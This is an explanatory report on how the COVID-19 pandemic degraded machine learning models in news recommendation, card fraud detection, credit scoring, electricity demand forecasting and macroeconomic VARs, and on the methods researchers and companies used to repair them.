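| Crisis, week 3 | 640 | 40% | 256 | 36 | 88% |
| After, week 1 | 877 | 10% | 88 | 12 | 88% |
| After, week 2 | 877 | 10% | 88 | 12 | 88% |

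Greater interest in pandemic articles raises clicks in the first week, and those clicks make the site show more of them. When readers' interest has returned to its level before the crisis, these articles still receive 88 clicks a week instead of 10, because the site shows almost nine times as many of them. In this example their share of the articles shown never falls, since two equally interesting subjects keep the shares they have. If readers grew tired of the pandemic and clicked on only 5 percent of the articles about it, the share would return to 10 percent after six weeks.

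No published study seems to have observed exposure in a live recommender keeping clicks up after a pandemic interest had faded. Kolb and colleagues could not have observed this because their recommendations never reached readers. The Deezer data are weak evidence that music listeners did not get stuck in their lockdown habits, since their listening changed again when countries reopened. But the measure shows only how much their listening changed, not whether they returned to their old music.

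Simulations support some of the earlier steps. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated people who sometimes follow recommendations and sometimes choose for themselves, while the recommender is retrained at intervals. They started the simulation from the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. In the final results, people who followed recommendations more often appeared to consume a wider variety of items. But when the researchers held fixed how often people followed recommendations and tracked the simulation over time, variety fell with every recommender they tried. Some of this decline is built into the simulation, because when people choose for themselves, 40 percent of their options are the items most popular with everyone and another 40 percent are the items they have chosen most often. The simulation also does not include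 sudden interests that later disappear.

Theory has mostly left out that case too. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) notes that researchers do not usually account for noise and sudden shifts in interest, and shows that certain kinds of random change in a user's interests can prevent a loop. The paper also defines a loop differently from the table. In the paper, the recommendations change the user's interest itself, which can grow without limit. Some researchers propose penalising a system for shifting its users' preferences in this way, but such a penalty would have nothing to correct in the table's loop, where only the exposure changes.

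The site in the example could detect that the extra interest has gone by dividing clicks by displays. In the first week after the crisis, readers clicked on 88 of the 877 pandemic articles displayed and 12 of the 123 others, about 10 percent in both cases. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* develops a more general method, which estimates the effect of recommending an item by adjusting for the system's own earlier predictions. The site needs a record of what it displayed, and it has to keep showing some other news. If pandemic articles had filled all 1,000 places, there would be no clicks on other articles for comparison.

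## 2020 to 2023: fraud detection and credit scoring

When customers' behaviour changed in 2020, card companies and lenders had to judge how risky the new behaviour was long before they knew the outcomes. A card company may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and a lender may wait more than a year to learn that a borrower will not repay.

### Why honest customers set off fraud alerts

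Card thieves rarely know the cardholder's habits, so an out-of-character payment is evidence of fraud. American Express looks for such payments with a model called Gen X, the subject of Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021). The model uses more than 1,000 decision trees, which are branching series of questions, such as whether the customer has visited the shop in the past six months and whether the amount is comparatively high. Together the trees produce a probability of fraud. If it exceeds a threshold, the company declines the payment and texts the customer to ask whether it was genuine.

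An unusual payment is weaker evidence of fraud when many honest customers change their habits at once, as with the large grocery orders in the earlier example. Because most payments are honest, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate (the share of honest payments that a model flags) produces many extra alerts. The table covers 1 million payments, of which 0.1 percent are fraudulent. The model is assumed to flag 80 percent of the frauds in both periods.

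| | Before | After behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,995 | 14,985 |
| Frauds flagged | 800 | 800 |
| All alerts | 5,795 | 15,785 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 13.8% | 5.1% |

The model still lets 98.5 percent of honest payments through, but the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud falls from about one in seven to one in twenty. If investigators can still check only 5,795 alerts and pick them at random, they will find about 294 of the 800 flagged frauds. Only a very large rise in fraud would restore the old share. Even with twice as many frauds, fewer than 10 percent of alerts would be correct.

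The company could correct the model if it knew which payments were honest, but it discovers false alarms much sooner than missed frauds. A customer whose payment it has wrongly declined can reply to the text message within minutes. A missed fraud usually stays hidden until the cardholder reports it. If the company stops flagging large grocery orders on 1 April, complaints about declined payments fall the same day, but any extra fraud may not show up until mid-April.

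Retraining on the newest records, which helped Instacart, is therefore riskier for fraud models. Instacart's shoppers recorded whether the flour was on the shelf as soon as they looked for it, but cardholders can take time to report fraud. In the table's example, the model misses 200 frauds. If cardholders have reported only half of them when the company retrains, the other 100 enter the training data as legitimate payments, and the new model learns to let similar frauds through.

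### What companies reported about their fraud models

American Express was preparing to introduce Gen X, a new version of its fraud detection model, when the lockdowns began. Its engineers typically develop each version on data from earlier in the same year, and in March 2020 many of the model's assumptions stopped holding. Customers went from one unfamiliar supermarket to another in search of supplies. People who used to shop in person bought pyjamas and prescriptions online, and many spent large sums at once. These changes set off new fraud alerts. According to Tech Brew, the company's fraud staff manually overrode the system for some types of transaction that a pre-pandemic model would probably flag, while the modelling team reworked Gen X.

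The team also added features to analyse customers' replies to fraud alerts faster. Testing was slow because the team struggled to get enough computing capacity from Amazon's cloud service, and testing one idea could take up to a month. Gen X went live for 10 percent of cardholders in November 2020 and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The process should have taken about three months but took nearly a year. Staff noticed no major problems after the launch, but the company's account includes no error rates from before or after March 2020.

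Featurespace, the fraud-software vendor that reported few problems, gave an explanation that fits the same mechanism. Its founder, David Excell, told Heaven that people were still using Amazon and Netflix as before but were not buying expensive items or spending in new places, both of which can raise suspicion. The adjustments for garden equipment and power tools dealt with uncharacteristic mid-priced purchases. Excell was describing his own company's product, and he spoke in May 2020, when cardholders might not yet have reported all the frauds from the first weeks.

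American Express saw customers spending in unfamiliar shops, whereas Featurespace saw them avoiding new places. They could both be right if they were describing different customers or different weeks. The effect on false alarms depends on whether the new unfamiliar payments outnumbered the holidays and expensive purchases that disappeared, and neither company released the figures needed to determine this.

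No card issuer or vendor appears to have published its fraud model's accuracy for the months before and after March 2020, or the number of legitimate payments the model declined. Americans reported more than 390,000 cases of credit card fraud in 2020, over 40 percent more than in 2019, according to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at American Express*. This increase does not establish that the models became less accurate, because reports would also rise if thieves made more attempts and the models caught the same share of them. The total also does not show how much of the increase came from new kinds of fraud.

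Fraud models may have wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) points out that Americans who were poor or not white had been more likely to pay cash in shops, so buying online departed more from their usual pattern. An uneven effect is plausible, but the article provides no data on declined payments.

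### The Bank of England's survey

The closest thing to an official measurement is a Bank of England survey from August 2020, which covered banks' models in general. The Bank asked banks operating in the UK how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. Around 35 percent reported a negative effect on the performance of their models, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). Half said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said less important.

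These percentages come from 26 banks, 17 of them British and nine foreign. The 35 percent represents about nine banks, so one bank more or fewer would change the figure by about four points. Participation was voluntary, but the 26 banks hold about 88 percent of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the Bank left them out because it judged the sample too small to represent the industry.

The survey provides little information about fraud models. Its question on model performance covered all the banks' uses of machine learning, and the answers show only whether effects were small or large. The Bank did not ask about causes. Bholat and colleagues suggest large economic changes as causes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (which lets borrowers pause or reduce their payments), and note that traditional models also needed recalibrating. The Bank of England's *How has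 Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) likewise attributes the effects to a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data alone. Such causes would affect credit models more directly than fraud models.

Models got worse while banks came to value them more, and the two are compatible. Banks were using machine learning to handle a surge in customer enquiries and applications for government-guaranteed loans, and a model that performs badly may need more investment. More of the surveyed banks reported an increase in funding or staff for planned projects (about 23 percent) than a decrease (11.5 percent), although New America links the survey to an expected slowdown in banks' spending on AI.

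### Missed payments that credit records did not show

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. It is based on records such as whether they pay on time and how much of their credit card limit they use. Lenders use scores directly or as inputs to their own models.

At the start of the pandemic, predictions based on earlier downturns were too pessimistic. American unemployment reached almost 15 percent in the second quarter of 2020. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) calculated from local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles that mortgage defaults should have peaked at 6.8 percent, but the actual rate averaged less than 2 percent.

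Government payments helped people keep up with their debts, and forbearance meant many others did not have to. A Federal Reserve note (2021) found that delinquency, the share of debts that are overdue, fell sharply for every type of debt among borrowers in the bottom quarter. It fell most for mortgages and student loans, where forbearance was mandatory.

Homeowners in forbearance could stop paying their mortgages without damaging their credit reports, which treated them as if they were still paying. A Federal Reserve analysis described in Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* found that the scores of homeowners who took mortgage relief rose by an average of 14 points, compared with 7 points for other borrowers. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021) reports that about 8 percent of borrowers were already behind on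 their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and that the vast majority appeared in the records as up to date after taking relief.

*Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021) attributes the rise in scores mainly to people using less of their credit card limits, especially in households with the lowest scores, so forbearance may not have been the main reason. A smaller card balance improves a household's finances, but the household may have paid off its card because it received relief money or had little to spend money on while shops and restaurants were closed. Both conditions were temporary.

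A lender training a model on these records has to treat the two kinds of improvement differently. The lender can mark a recorded payment as missing data if it never took place. Payments that borrowers did make are recorded correctly, but they show how people repay when they have relief. A model with no input for relief will make the same prediction for borrowers who have none.

In hospitals, too, missing records could make patients seem to be at lower risk than they were. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied a University of Pennsylvania algorithm that estimates a cancer patient's probability of dying within 180 days. If the estimate is 10 percent or more, the algorithm prompts doctors to discuss the patient's wishes for care. Among patients who died within that time, it had flagged 58.8 percent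 before the pandemic but only 42.3 percent between June and December 2020. Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were similar in both periods, but the share of appointments with no preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7 to 24.1 percent. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5 percent for appointments without tests and 14.0 percent for those with them. Before the pandemic, patients who rarely saw a doctor may well have been healthier, but in 2020 many sick people stayed away too. The study could not rule out unmeasured changes in how ill the patients were, so missing tests are a likely but unproven cause of the extra misses. The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that the algorithm's overall ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients did not markedly decline, even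 though it flagged fewer high-risk patients.

### Higher scores and later defaults

If relief made some borrowers look safer than they were, people whose scores had recently risen should have repaid less reliably than their new scores implied. According to Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study*, TransUnion, which collects credit records, tested this by examining people who took out personal loans in the third quarter of 2021 after their scores had risen. Their delinquency rate resembled that of borrowers who had scored 25 points lower in 2017 and 2018. The gap was also 25 points for credit cards, but 10 points for car loans.

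Part of this gap may reflect financial strain among borrowers generally. The Federal Reserve (2024) found that delinquency on car loans and credit cards rose across all score ranges after 2021, so borrowers whose scores had never changed also fell behind more often. Comparing them with borrowers whose scores had recently risen, in the same year, would separate the effect of inflated scores from that of the economy.

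The number of people with recently improved scores was large enough to matter to lenders. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, tracked people who had recently reached a score of 600 and found the biggest increase among those who reached it between the second quarter of 2020 and the end of 2021. The Philadelphia Fed (2024) found that people with low scores gained the most, and that the gap between high and low scorers stayed narrower until the third quarter of 2023. Lenders appear to have acted on the new scores, since people who moved into a better risk category received higher credit card limits.

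TransUnion maintained that scores still ranked borrowers extremely well. An executive at the credit-scoring company FICO made a similar defence in Financial Advisor's *Credit Scores Got a Boost in Pandemic but Lenders Should Be Wary*, saying that a score measures how risky one group is compared with another, not a fixed rate of default. As relief ended, the chance of repayment at any given score was moving back towards its pre-pandemic level. The lender Upgrade, however, gave scores less weight in its decisions.

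FICO's point is correct, but a lender also has to know the level of risk to set an interest rate. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing from borrowers who default and wants a 5 percent return. A model trained on relief-period records predicts that 6 percent of borrowers will default, so the lender charges 11.7 percent interest. If 10 percent default, the return is only 0.5 percent, and the lender should have charged 16.7 percent. This can happen even if the model ranks borrowers correctly, and its AUC would not reveal the problem because AUC depends only on the ranking.

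The ranking was also imperfect. TransUnion's figures imply that someone whose score had recently risen to 670 was about as risky as a borrower with a score of 645 before the pandemic. A lender would have ranked that person above someone with a stable 660, who was probably safer.

### Loans made during the relief period

The American company Upstart, whose machine-learning model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default, has published some of the most detailed information about how such a model performed in these years. In its report for the second quarter of 2022, Upstart said that government assistance had led to unusually few defaults from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021. Most of the assistance programmes then expired, and defaults returned to pre-pandemic levels, with the largest increases among the riskiest borrowers.

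Upstart compares the performance of each year's loans with the returns that banks and investors expected when borrowers took them out. By mid-2022, it forecast that all the loans investors bought from 2018 to 2020 would meet or exceed those targets, but the loans they bought in 2021 were falling short. Loans kept by banks, including those from 2021, were still on target. In its *UPST Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Upstart attributed investors' more variable results to the wider range of risk they accepted.

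The timing suggests that the expectations for 2021 loans depended on relief continuing. Many people who borrowed in 2020 made their first year of payments while assistance was still available. Those who borrowed in 2021 did so when repayments were unusually good, but many of their payments came due after assistance had ended. On Upstart's *Leaders in Lending* podcast, co-founder Paul Gu said that every type of borrower was doing better than expected in mid-2021, but almost every borrower was doing worse than expected in mid-2022.

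Upstart's own figures strengthen this interpretation. If defaults had only returned to pre-pandemic levels and the loans still missed their targets, the targets were probably based on fewer defaults than were normal before the pandemic. A change in the mix of borrowers or in how early they repaid could also explain the shortfall. Upstart does not disclose which records it used to train its 2021 models or how many defaults they predicted, so the figures cannot prove that training on relief-period data caused the shortfall. Inflation also reached about 9.1 percent in June 2022, which could have pushed defaults above the predictions of even a model that had assessed every borrower correctly in 2021.

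By 2022, Upstart had added economic data such as unemployment and inflation to its models. Like the lockdown input for the fraud model described earlier, such inputs can turn concept drift into data drift, but only if the training data reflect how they affect repayment. In 2020, unemployment rose sharply while delinquency fell, so a model trained mainly on that year's data could assign no extra risk to high unemployment.

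Upstart (2023) later launched a monthly index of how much the economy raises or lowers defaults on its loans. A reading of 1 means defaults are at their long-run average, and 1.25 means they are 25 percent higher. Upstart calculates the index by adding calendar time to a model that already accounts for borrower and loan characteristics, then measuring how the predicted risk changes with the date alone.

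The model behind the index tracks each loan monthly through the stages of lateness, which partly makes up for delayed labels. According to Upstart, a default comes three to five months after the first missed payment. If someone borrowed in January 2021 and stopped paying in November, the default would appear between February and April 2022, and by then the lender would have made another year's loans using the same assumptions. Tracking late payments gives an earlier warning, except when relief keeps borrowers from falling behind.

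Upstart calibrates its predictions for new loans to the latest economic conditions and acknowledges that it can't accurately forecast future ones. When the index rises significantly after Upstart has approved a group of loans, those loans typically default more often than expected. In mid-2021, calibrating to the latest conditions would have meant assuming that borrowers would continue to repay as well as they did while receiving pandemic relief.

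The index alone cannot show how much of the 2021 shortfall came from inflated credit records and how much from a worse economy, since both would raise defaults in 2022. Loans made in 2019 could help separate the two causes, because lenders approved them on pre-pandemic records. If those loans also defaulted in 2022 more often than is usual for their age, the economy must have contributed. If only the 2021 loans did worse than usual, inflated records would be the more likely cause.

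The index was between 1.4 and 1.5 for much of 2025, according to Upstart (2026), and the reading published on 3 November 2026 was 1.53. The end of relief in 2021 is unlikely to explain why defaults were still about 50 percent above the long-run average five years later.

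## 2020 to 2024: repairing forecasts and deciding what to do with pandemic data

Grid operators, unlike lenders, know within hours whether a prediction was wrong. Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, so production has to roughly match demand at each moment, and operators plan it from demand forecasts. Many also publish actual demand for every hour or half-hour. Researchers could therefore compare different repairs on the same lockdown weeks, which makes electricity demand the best-measured case of a forecast that failed in March 2020.

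### How the French forecast failed

EDF, France's main electricity provider, relies on generalized additive models, which calculate demand as a sum of separate effects. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested ways of repairing such a model. The three researchers, who work at EDF, used this form:

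demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + noise

Each x is an input and each f is a curve fitted to past data. The curves include one for the effect of the time of year and others for the effects of temperature. Further terms account for the day of the week and demand at the same time one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

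They measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of true demand. The model's MAPE was 1.39 percent from September 2019 to 15 March 2020, 4.83 percent in the first month of lockdown and 3.12 percent from then until 7 June. Forecasts made in real time would have been somewhat less accurate, because the researchers used recorded temperatures and a working forecaster has only a weather forecast.

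The model overestimated demand even though one of its inputs, the previous day's demand, had already fallen. It had learned from years of data how demand changes from one day to the next, including the rise from Sunday to Monday when people go back to work. During lockdown, every day's pattern of use came to resemble a Saturday's, but the model kept adding the Monday rise, which no longer happened.

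The table gives the MAPE of the main methods that Obst and colleagues compared.

| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter without a break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
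| Correction from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Correction from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Mix without the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Mix with the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

### Learning from each day's error

In their simpler repairs, Obst and colleagues kept the shapes of the curves and changed only the weight of each effect, because a few days of lockdown data are not enough to refit every curve. They multiplied each effect by a coefficient θ, which made the forecast θ₀ + θ₁f₁(x₁) + θ₂f₂(x₂) + … and meant that repairing the model required adjusting only about ten numbers.

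Exponential forgetting re-estimates the multipliers as each new observation arrives. It gives an error from s days ago the weight e^(−μs), so a larger μ means faster forgetting. The researchers chose μ by testing it on the last year of their training data. That year was ordinary, so the chosen value suited slow change, and the MAPE in the first month of lockdown was still 3.94 percent.

A Kalman filter also updates the multipliers with every observation, but it calculates how large each update should be. It treats the true multipliers as hidden quantities that may drift over time, and it stores both an estimate of them and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. With only one multiplier θ, an input fixed at 1 and uncertainty P, the steps are as follows:

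1. Forecast demand from the current θ.
2. Compare the forecast with actual demand to get the error.
3. Add to θ the error times P/(P + σ²), where σ² is the variance of ordinary noise.
4. Reduce P, because θ now rests on more data, then add a small amount to allow for drift.

After years of ordinary data, P is small, so the filter treats most of a large error as noise and barely changes θ. Obst and colleagues corrected this by adding a large amount to P once, at the start of lockdown. If the addition makes P equal to σ² and there is no further drift, the filter corrects half of the first day's error, a third of the next day's and a quarter of the one after. This is equivalent to averaging the days since the break, with the estimate from earlier years counting as one extra day.

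Adding the break reduced the MAPE from 3.66 to 2.73 percent in the first month and from 1.89 to 1.62 percent afterwards. The researchers, rather than the filter, identified the break. They dated it to 16 March, the day before lockdown officially began, because behaviour had already changed. Forecasters can set a date this way when a government announces a lockdown, but not when customers change their habits gradually or without notice.

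Fine-tuning can also change the shapes of the curves. It starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps, each of which reduces the error on the lockdown data. Stopping early keeps the model close to the old one wherever the new data contain little information. The results were almost as good as the Kalman filter's. In the 8 pm model, only the coefficients on earlier demand changed noticeably. Monday's fell the most and Saturday's rose, which fits the explanation that the old model relied on a weekly rhythm that had disappeared. The temperature coefficients did not move, but a month of spring data could hardly have shown how a country in lockdown responds to a cold January.

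### Borrowing from Italy and from Saturdays

All of these repairs need some lockdown data before they help. Italy had entered a national lockdown on 9 March, about a week before France, so Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a model of Italian demand and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added them to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the corrected model had a root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original model and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break.

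The Italian data helped in the first days of the shock but were a poor guide to how long it would last in France, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month. By then the correction based on Italian data had a MAPE of 6.09 percent, nearly twice that of the uncorrected model. Fine-tuning the corrected model on French data as they came in removed the problem.

Obst and colleagues also tried forecasting every day as if it were a Saturday. This forecast alone was less accurate than the original model in both lockdown periods, but it improved a weighted average of all the forecasts, in which an algorithm gave more weight to those that had recently improved the result. Without the Saturday forecast, the average had a MAPE of 3.01 percent in the first month, worse than the Kalman filter with a break. Adding the Saturday forecast reduced the MAPE to 2.54 percent,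 the lowest for that month.

Including the Saturday forecast helped because it was too low, while the other forecasts were mostly too high. Suppose true demand is 50 gigawatts, the other forecasts all say 52 and the Saturday forecast says 46. Averaging only the other forecasts gives 52, an error of 4 percent. Giving the Saturday forecast a quarter of the weight brings the average down to 50.5, an error of 1 percent. From mid-April the other methods had lost most of their bias, so the Saturday forecast had little to offset and including it made the average slightly worse.

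Wang and Wang (2021) used the same resemblance differently in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, a study of New York State. They trained three kinds of neural network on demand from before the state's stay-at-home order of 22 March and tested them on the ten weeks after it. The earlier records included hundreds of weekend days, when most people had not gone to work. Training on weekends alone reduced the MAPE of their benchmark network from 5.32 to 3.85 percent. The other two improved less, from 4.48 to 4.04 percent and from 4.85 to 4.13 percent.

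### Measuring what changed

The French methods use the size of the errors and need no information about why demand fell. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tried to give the model a measurement of the cause by using mobility data. They first compared the errors in grid operators' published forecasts for days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28 percent too high on average in 2019 and 5.39 percent too high in 2020, although by then people had been staying at home for a month and staff had adjusted the forecasts by hand. Germany's went from 3.51 percent too low to 2.49 percent too high, a smaller error in the opposite direction. The study of American electricity demand mentioned earlier found that California's average error was smaller in 2020 than in 2019, so the result must depend on the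 days and measure researchers choose.

As a measure of the cause, Chen and colleagues used mobility data, which Google and Apple published during the pandemic. Google reported how visits to workplaces, shops, stations and other places compared with a five-week period in January and February 2020. Apple reported how often people asked its maps for directions. The researchers then tested four versions of a neural network on 12 regions in the United States and Europe in the first half of May 2020:

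- a network trained on 2018 and 2019, without mobility data
- the same network trained only on data from 15 February to 30 April 2020
- a network trained on those same weeks with mobility data added
- a network with mobility data that also learned from several regions at once

In the pooled version, the regions shared the first three layers of the network, and each had its own final layers. Data from Boston could therefore improve the forecast for Seattle without the model having to assume that both cities responded in the same way.

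The MAPE averaged over the 12 regions was 11.4 percent for the original network and 11.3 percent for the retrained one. Retraining helped a great deal in France and Seattle but made the forecast worse in seven regions. Adding mobility data lowered the average to 5.4 percent, and pooling the regions lowered it to 3.1 percent. Without pooling, the networks trained on recent weeks did much worse in the second week of the test than in the first, a sign that they had overfitted their small training sets.

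These gains look large partly because the starting point was poor. For France, the original network had a MAPE of 22.7 percent, while EDF's unrepaired model had 3.1 percent over a longer period that included the same two weeks. The best network with mobility data reached 4.1 percent for France, and the Kalman filter reached 1.6 percent without any mobility data. The tests differ somewhat, and the French researchers had the advantage of using recorded temperatures, but measuring the cause of the disruption through mobility data did not make up for a weak model.

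Other tests gave mixed results. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that a neural network's MAPE for New York City rose from 3.10 percent before 21 March to 8.63 percent between then and the end of June. Updating the network on new observations left the error at 8.73 percent, while a simple correction based on mobility reduced it to 5.25 percent. A correction based on confirmed COVID-19 cases helped less, and it made one of the other models they tested worse. For New York State, Wang and Wang found that networks given mobility data had MAPEs of 4.84 to 5.26 percent, while the same networks given weather data had MAPEs of 4.04 to 4.26 percent. Networks given case counts did worst, at 5.38 to 8.05 percent. Case counts are less directly related to electricity use than trips to work are, since the same number of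 infections can occur during a strict lockdown or while offices are open.

Retraining failed in the tests by Chen and by Ruan, but updating the model worked well in France, probably because fewer quantities had to change. The French filter adjusted about ten multipliers after every observation, in a model that already described demand well. Chen and colleagues trained a whole network on 11 weeks of data and then left it unchanged.

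Mobility data help a model separate a real change in electricity demand from noise, but they don't allow an earlier correction than forecast errors do. Nobody publishes forecasts of movement, so Chen and colleagues used today's trips to predict tomorrow's demand, and by then a Kalman filter has today's error too. When demand is 3 percent below forecast on a Monday, the filter has to estimate how much of the gap is real, but a model that also sees a one-third drop in trips to work can apply the full correction at once. The link between trips and electricity use may change, however. A relationship learned in April, when offices were dark and homes needed little heating, may not hold in July if people working at home turn on air conditioners.

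Forecasts more than a day or so ahead have to assume a level of movement. Chen and colleagues' model could estimate how people staying at home affected electricity demand, but it couldn't predict whether they would still be doing so months later. The team therefore made two projections of Seattle's demand for the following January, one with movement at 90 percent of normal and one with it still at its May 2020 level. Peak demand was over 300 megawatts lower in the second.

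### A fall of eight weeks

A simple example shows why no correction based on past errors can answer that question. Demand is steady at 100, falls to 85 for eight weeks and then returns to 100. A forecaster uses exponential smoothing, a basic method that moves the forecast part of the way towards each new figure:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

The smoothing weight α is the share of each error that the forecaster corrects. The table compares weights of 0.1 and 0.6.

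| Week | Actual demand | Forecast, α = 0.1 | Forecast, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 85 | 98.5 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 85 | 95.9 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 85 | 92.2 | 85.0 |
| 9 | 100 | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| 12 | 100 | 93.8 | 99.0 |
| 16 | 100 | 95.9 | 100.0 |

Over the eight weeks of low demand, the high-weight forecast has an average error of 3.1, compared with 10.7 for the low-weight forecast. In the week when demand returns, the high-weight forecast does worse. It has adapted fully to the lower level and misses by 15, while the low-weight forecast misses by only 8.5 because it never fully adapted. The high-weight forecast then recovers within a few weeks, but the low-weight forecast is still 4 points too low eight weeks after demand came back.

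Like a short training window, though, the high weight reduces accuracy in ordinary times. If demand fluctuates around a constant level, a weight of α makes the typical error √(2/(2 − α)) times the smallest possible. The error is 3 percent above the minimum with a weight of 0.1 and 20 percent above it with 0.6. A filter with a break partly avoids this problem by correcting quickly at first and more slowly later, but it needs a second break when demand returns.

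Neither weight helps predict how long the fall will last. After four weeks, the forecast for every later week is 94.8 with the low weight and 85.4 with the high one. These forecasts wouldn't change if the fall were going to last a year instead of eight weeks, because the first four weeks of data would be the same. Forecasters have to get information about the length from outside the series, such as from a government's reopening plan or the course of an earlier lockdown elsewhere.

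### Forecasting a year ahead

A next-day forecast recovers soon after demand does. But operators also plan maintenance and trade electricity months ahead, and a mistake about how long the fall in demand will last can make these longer forecasts wrong throughout. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) made hourly forecasts up to a year ahead for 24 European countries, training each on four years of data. Their model is similar to EDF's but adds a level that tracks slow changes caused by the economy. They estimate this level by exponential smoothing and assume that it stays at its last estimated value throughout the forecast.

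The French lockdown lasted about eight weeks. The smoothing weight in the French forecasts averaged 0.33, which is high enough for the estimated level to move about 96 percent of the way to a lower level of demand in eight weeks. French demand returned almost to its earlier level soon after the restrictions ended, but the forecasts made in spring 2020 predicted unrealistically low demand for much of the following year.

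Zimmermann and Ziel then added a lockdown variable, set to 1 in any week with at least one day of lockdown and to 0 otherwise. The model could now attribute the fall to lockdown and leave the underlying level near where it had been. It estimated that lockdown reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 gigawatts in Germany. The table gives the average error in gigawatts over forecasts from 100 starting dates, only a few of which fell in spring 2020.

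| | With the level | Without the level | With the level and lockdown variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.76 | 3.53 | 3.60 |
| Germany | 2.32 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The lockdown variable helped in both countries, but in France the model with no moving level did even better. Zimmermann and Ziel argue against dropping the level, because economic growth, energy prices and population shift demand permanently. A model that always forecast a return to normal would handle lockdown correctly but miss those lasting changes.

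They named this version "Covid Oracle" because it used lockdown dates that nobody knew in advance. A forecaster in April 2020 could have set the lockdown variable to 1 for the current week, but would have had to guess when to change it back to 0 and whether to set it to 1 again for the winter. The variable is more realistic for handling old data. By 2022 the dates were known, so a model with this variable could learn from 2020 without treating lockdown as part of the normal level.

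### Pandemic months as training data

Anyone who fits a model to several years of data faces a similar decision about spring 2020. Macroeconomists debated it in the most detail. Many of their series have only one figure a month, so they cannot discard data freely, and a few extreme months can distort the whole model. Their most common tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several series, such as unemployment, consumption and prices, from the recent values of all of them.

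Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, fitted a VAR to US data from December 1988 to May 2020. Only three of the 378 months came from the pandemic, but in April 2020 the unemployment rate rose 10 percentage points, about 100 times its typical monthly change. Standard fitting methods square the errors, so an error 100 times the usual size counts as much as 10,000 ordinary ones. When they treated the three months like any others, the model's predictions became explosive and made no economic sense.

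Their remedy was to let the size of the shocks change:

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ contains this month's values, the matrices B₁ to Bₚ describe how they depend on earlier months, and εₜ is a shock of ordinary size. The factor sₜ is 1 before March 2020, and the model estimates it separately for March, April and May, with most likely values of about 17, 70 and 20. Dividing each month's data by sₜ makes the shocks comparable and gives the month a weight of 1/sₜ². April 2020 counts for about 1/4,900 of an ordinary month, and the three pandemic months together count for less than 1/100 of an ordinary month.

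With weights that small, deleting the three months gives almost the same coefficients, and Lenza and Primiceri accept deletion for estimating them. They object to it when the model is used to measure how uncertain its forecasts are. A model estimated without data from spring 2020 will produce forecast ranges suited to calm years. In their model, the part of sₜ above 1 shrinks by about 20 percent a month after May. If sₜ starts at 20, shocks are still five times their normal size in December 2020 and more than twice their normal size in May 2021. The data ended in May 2020, so this rate of decline was an assumption.

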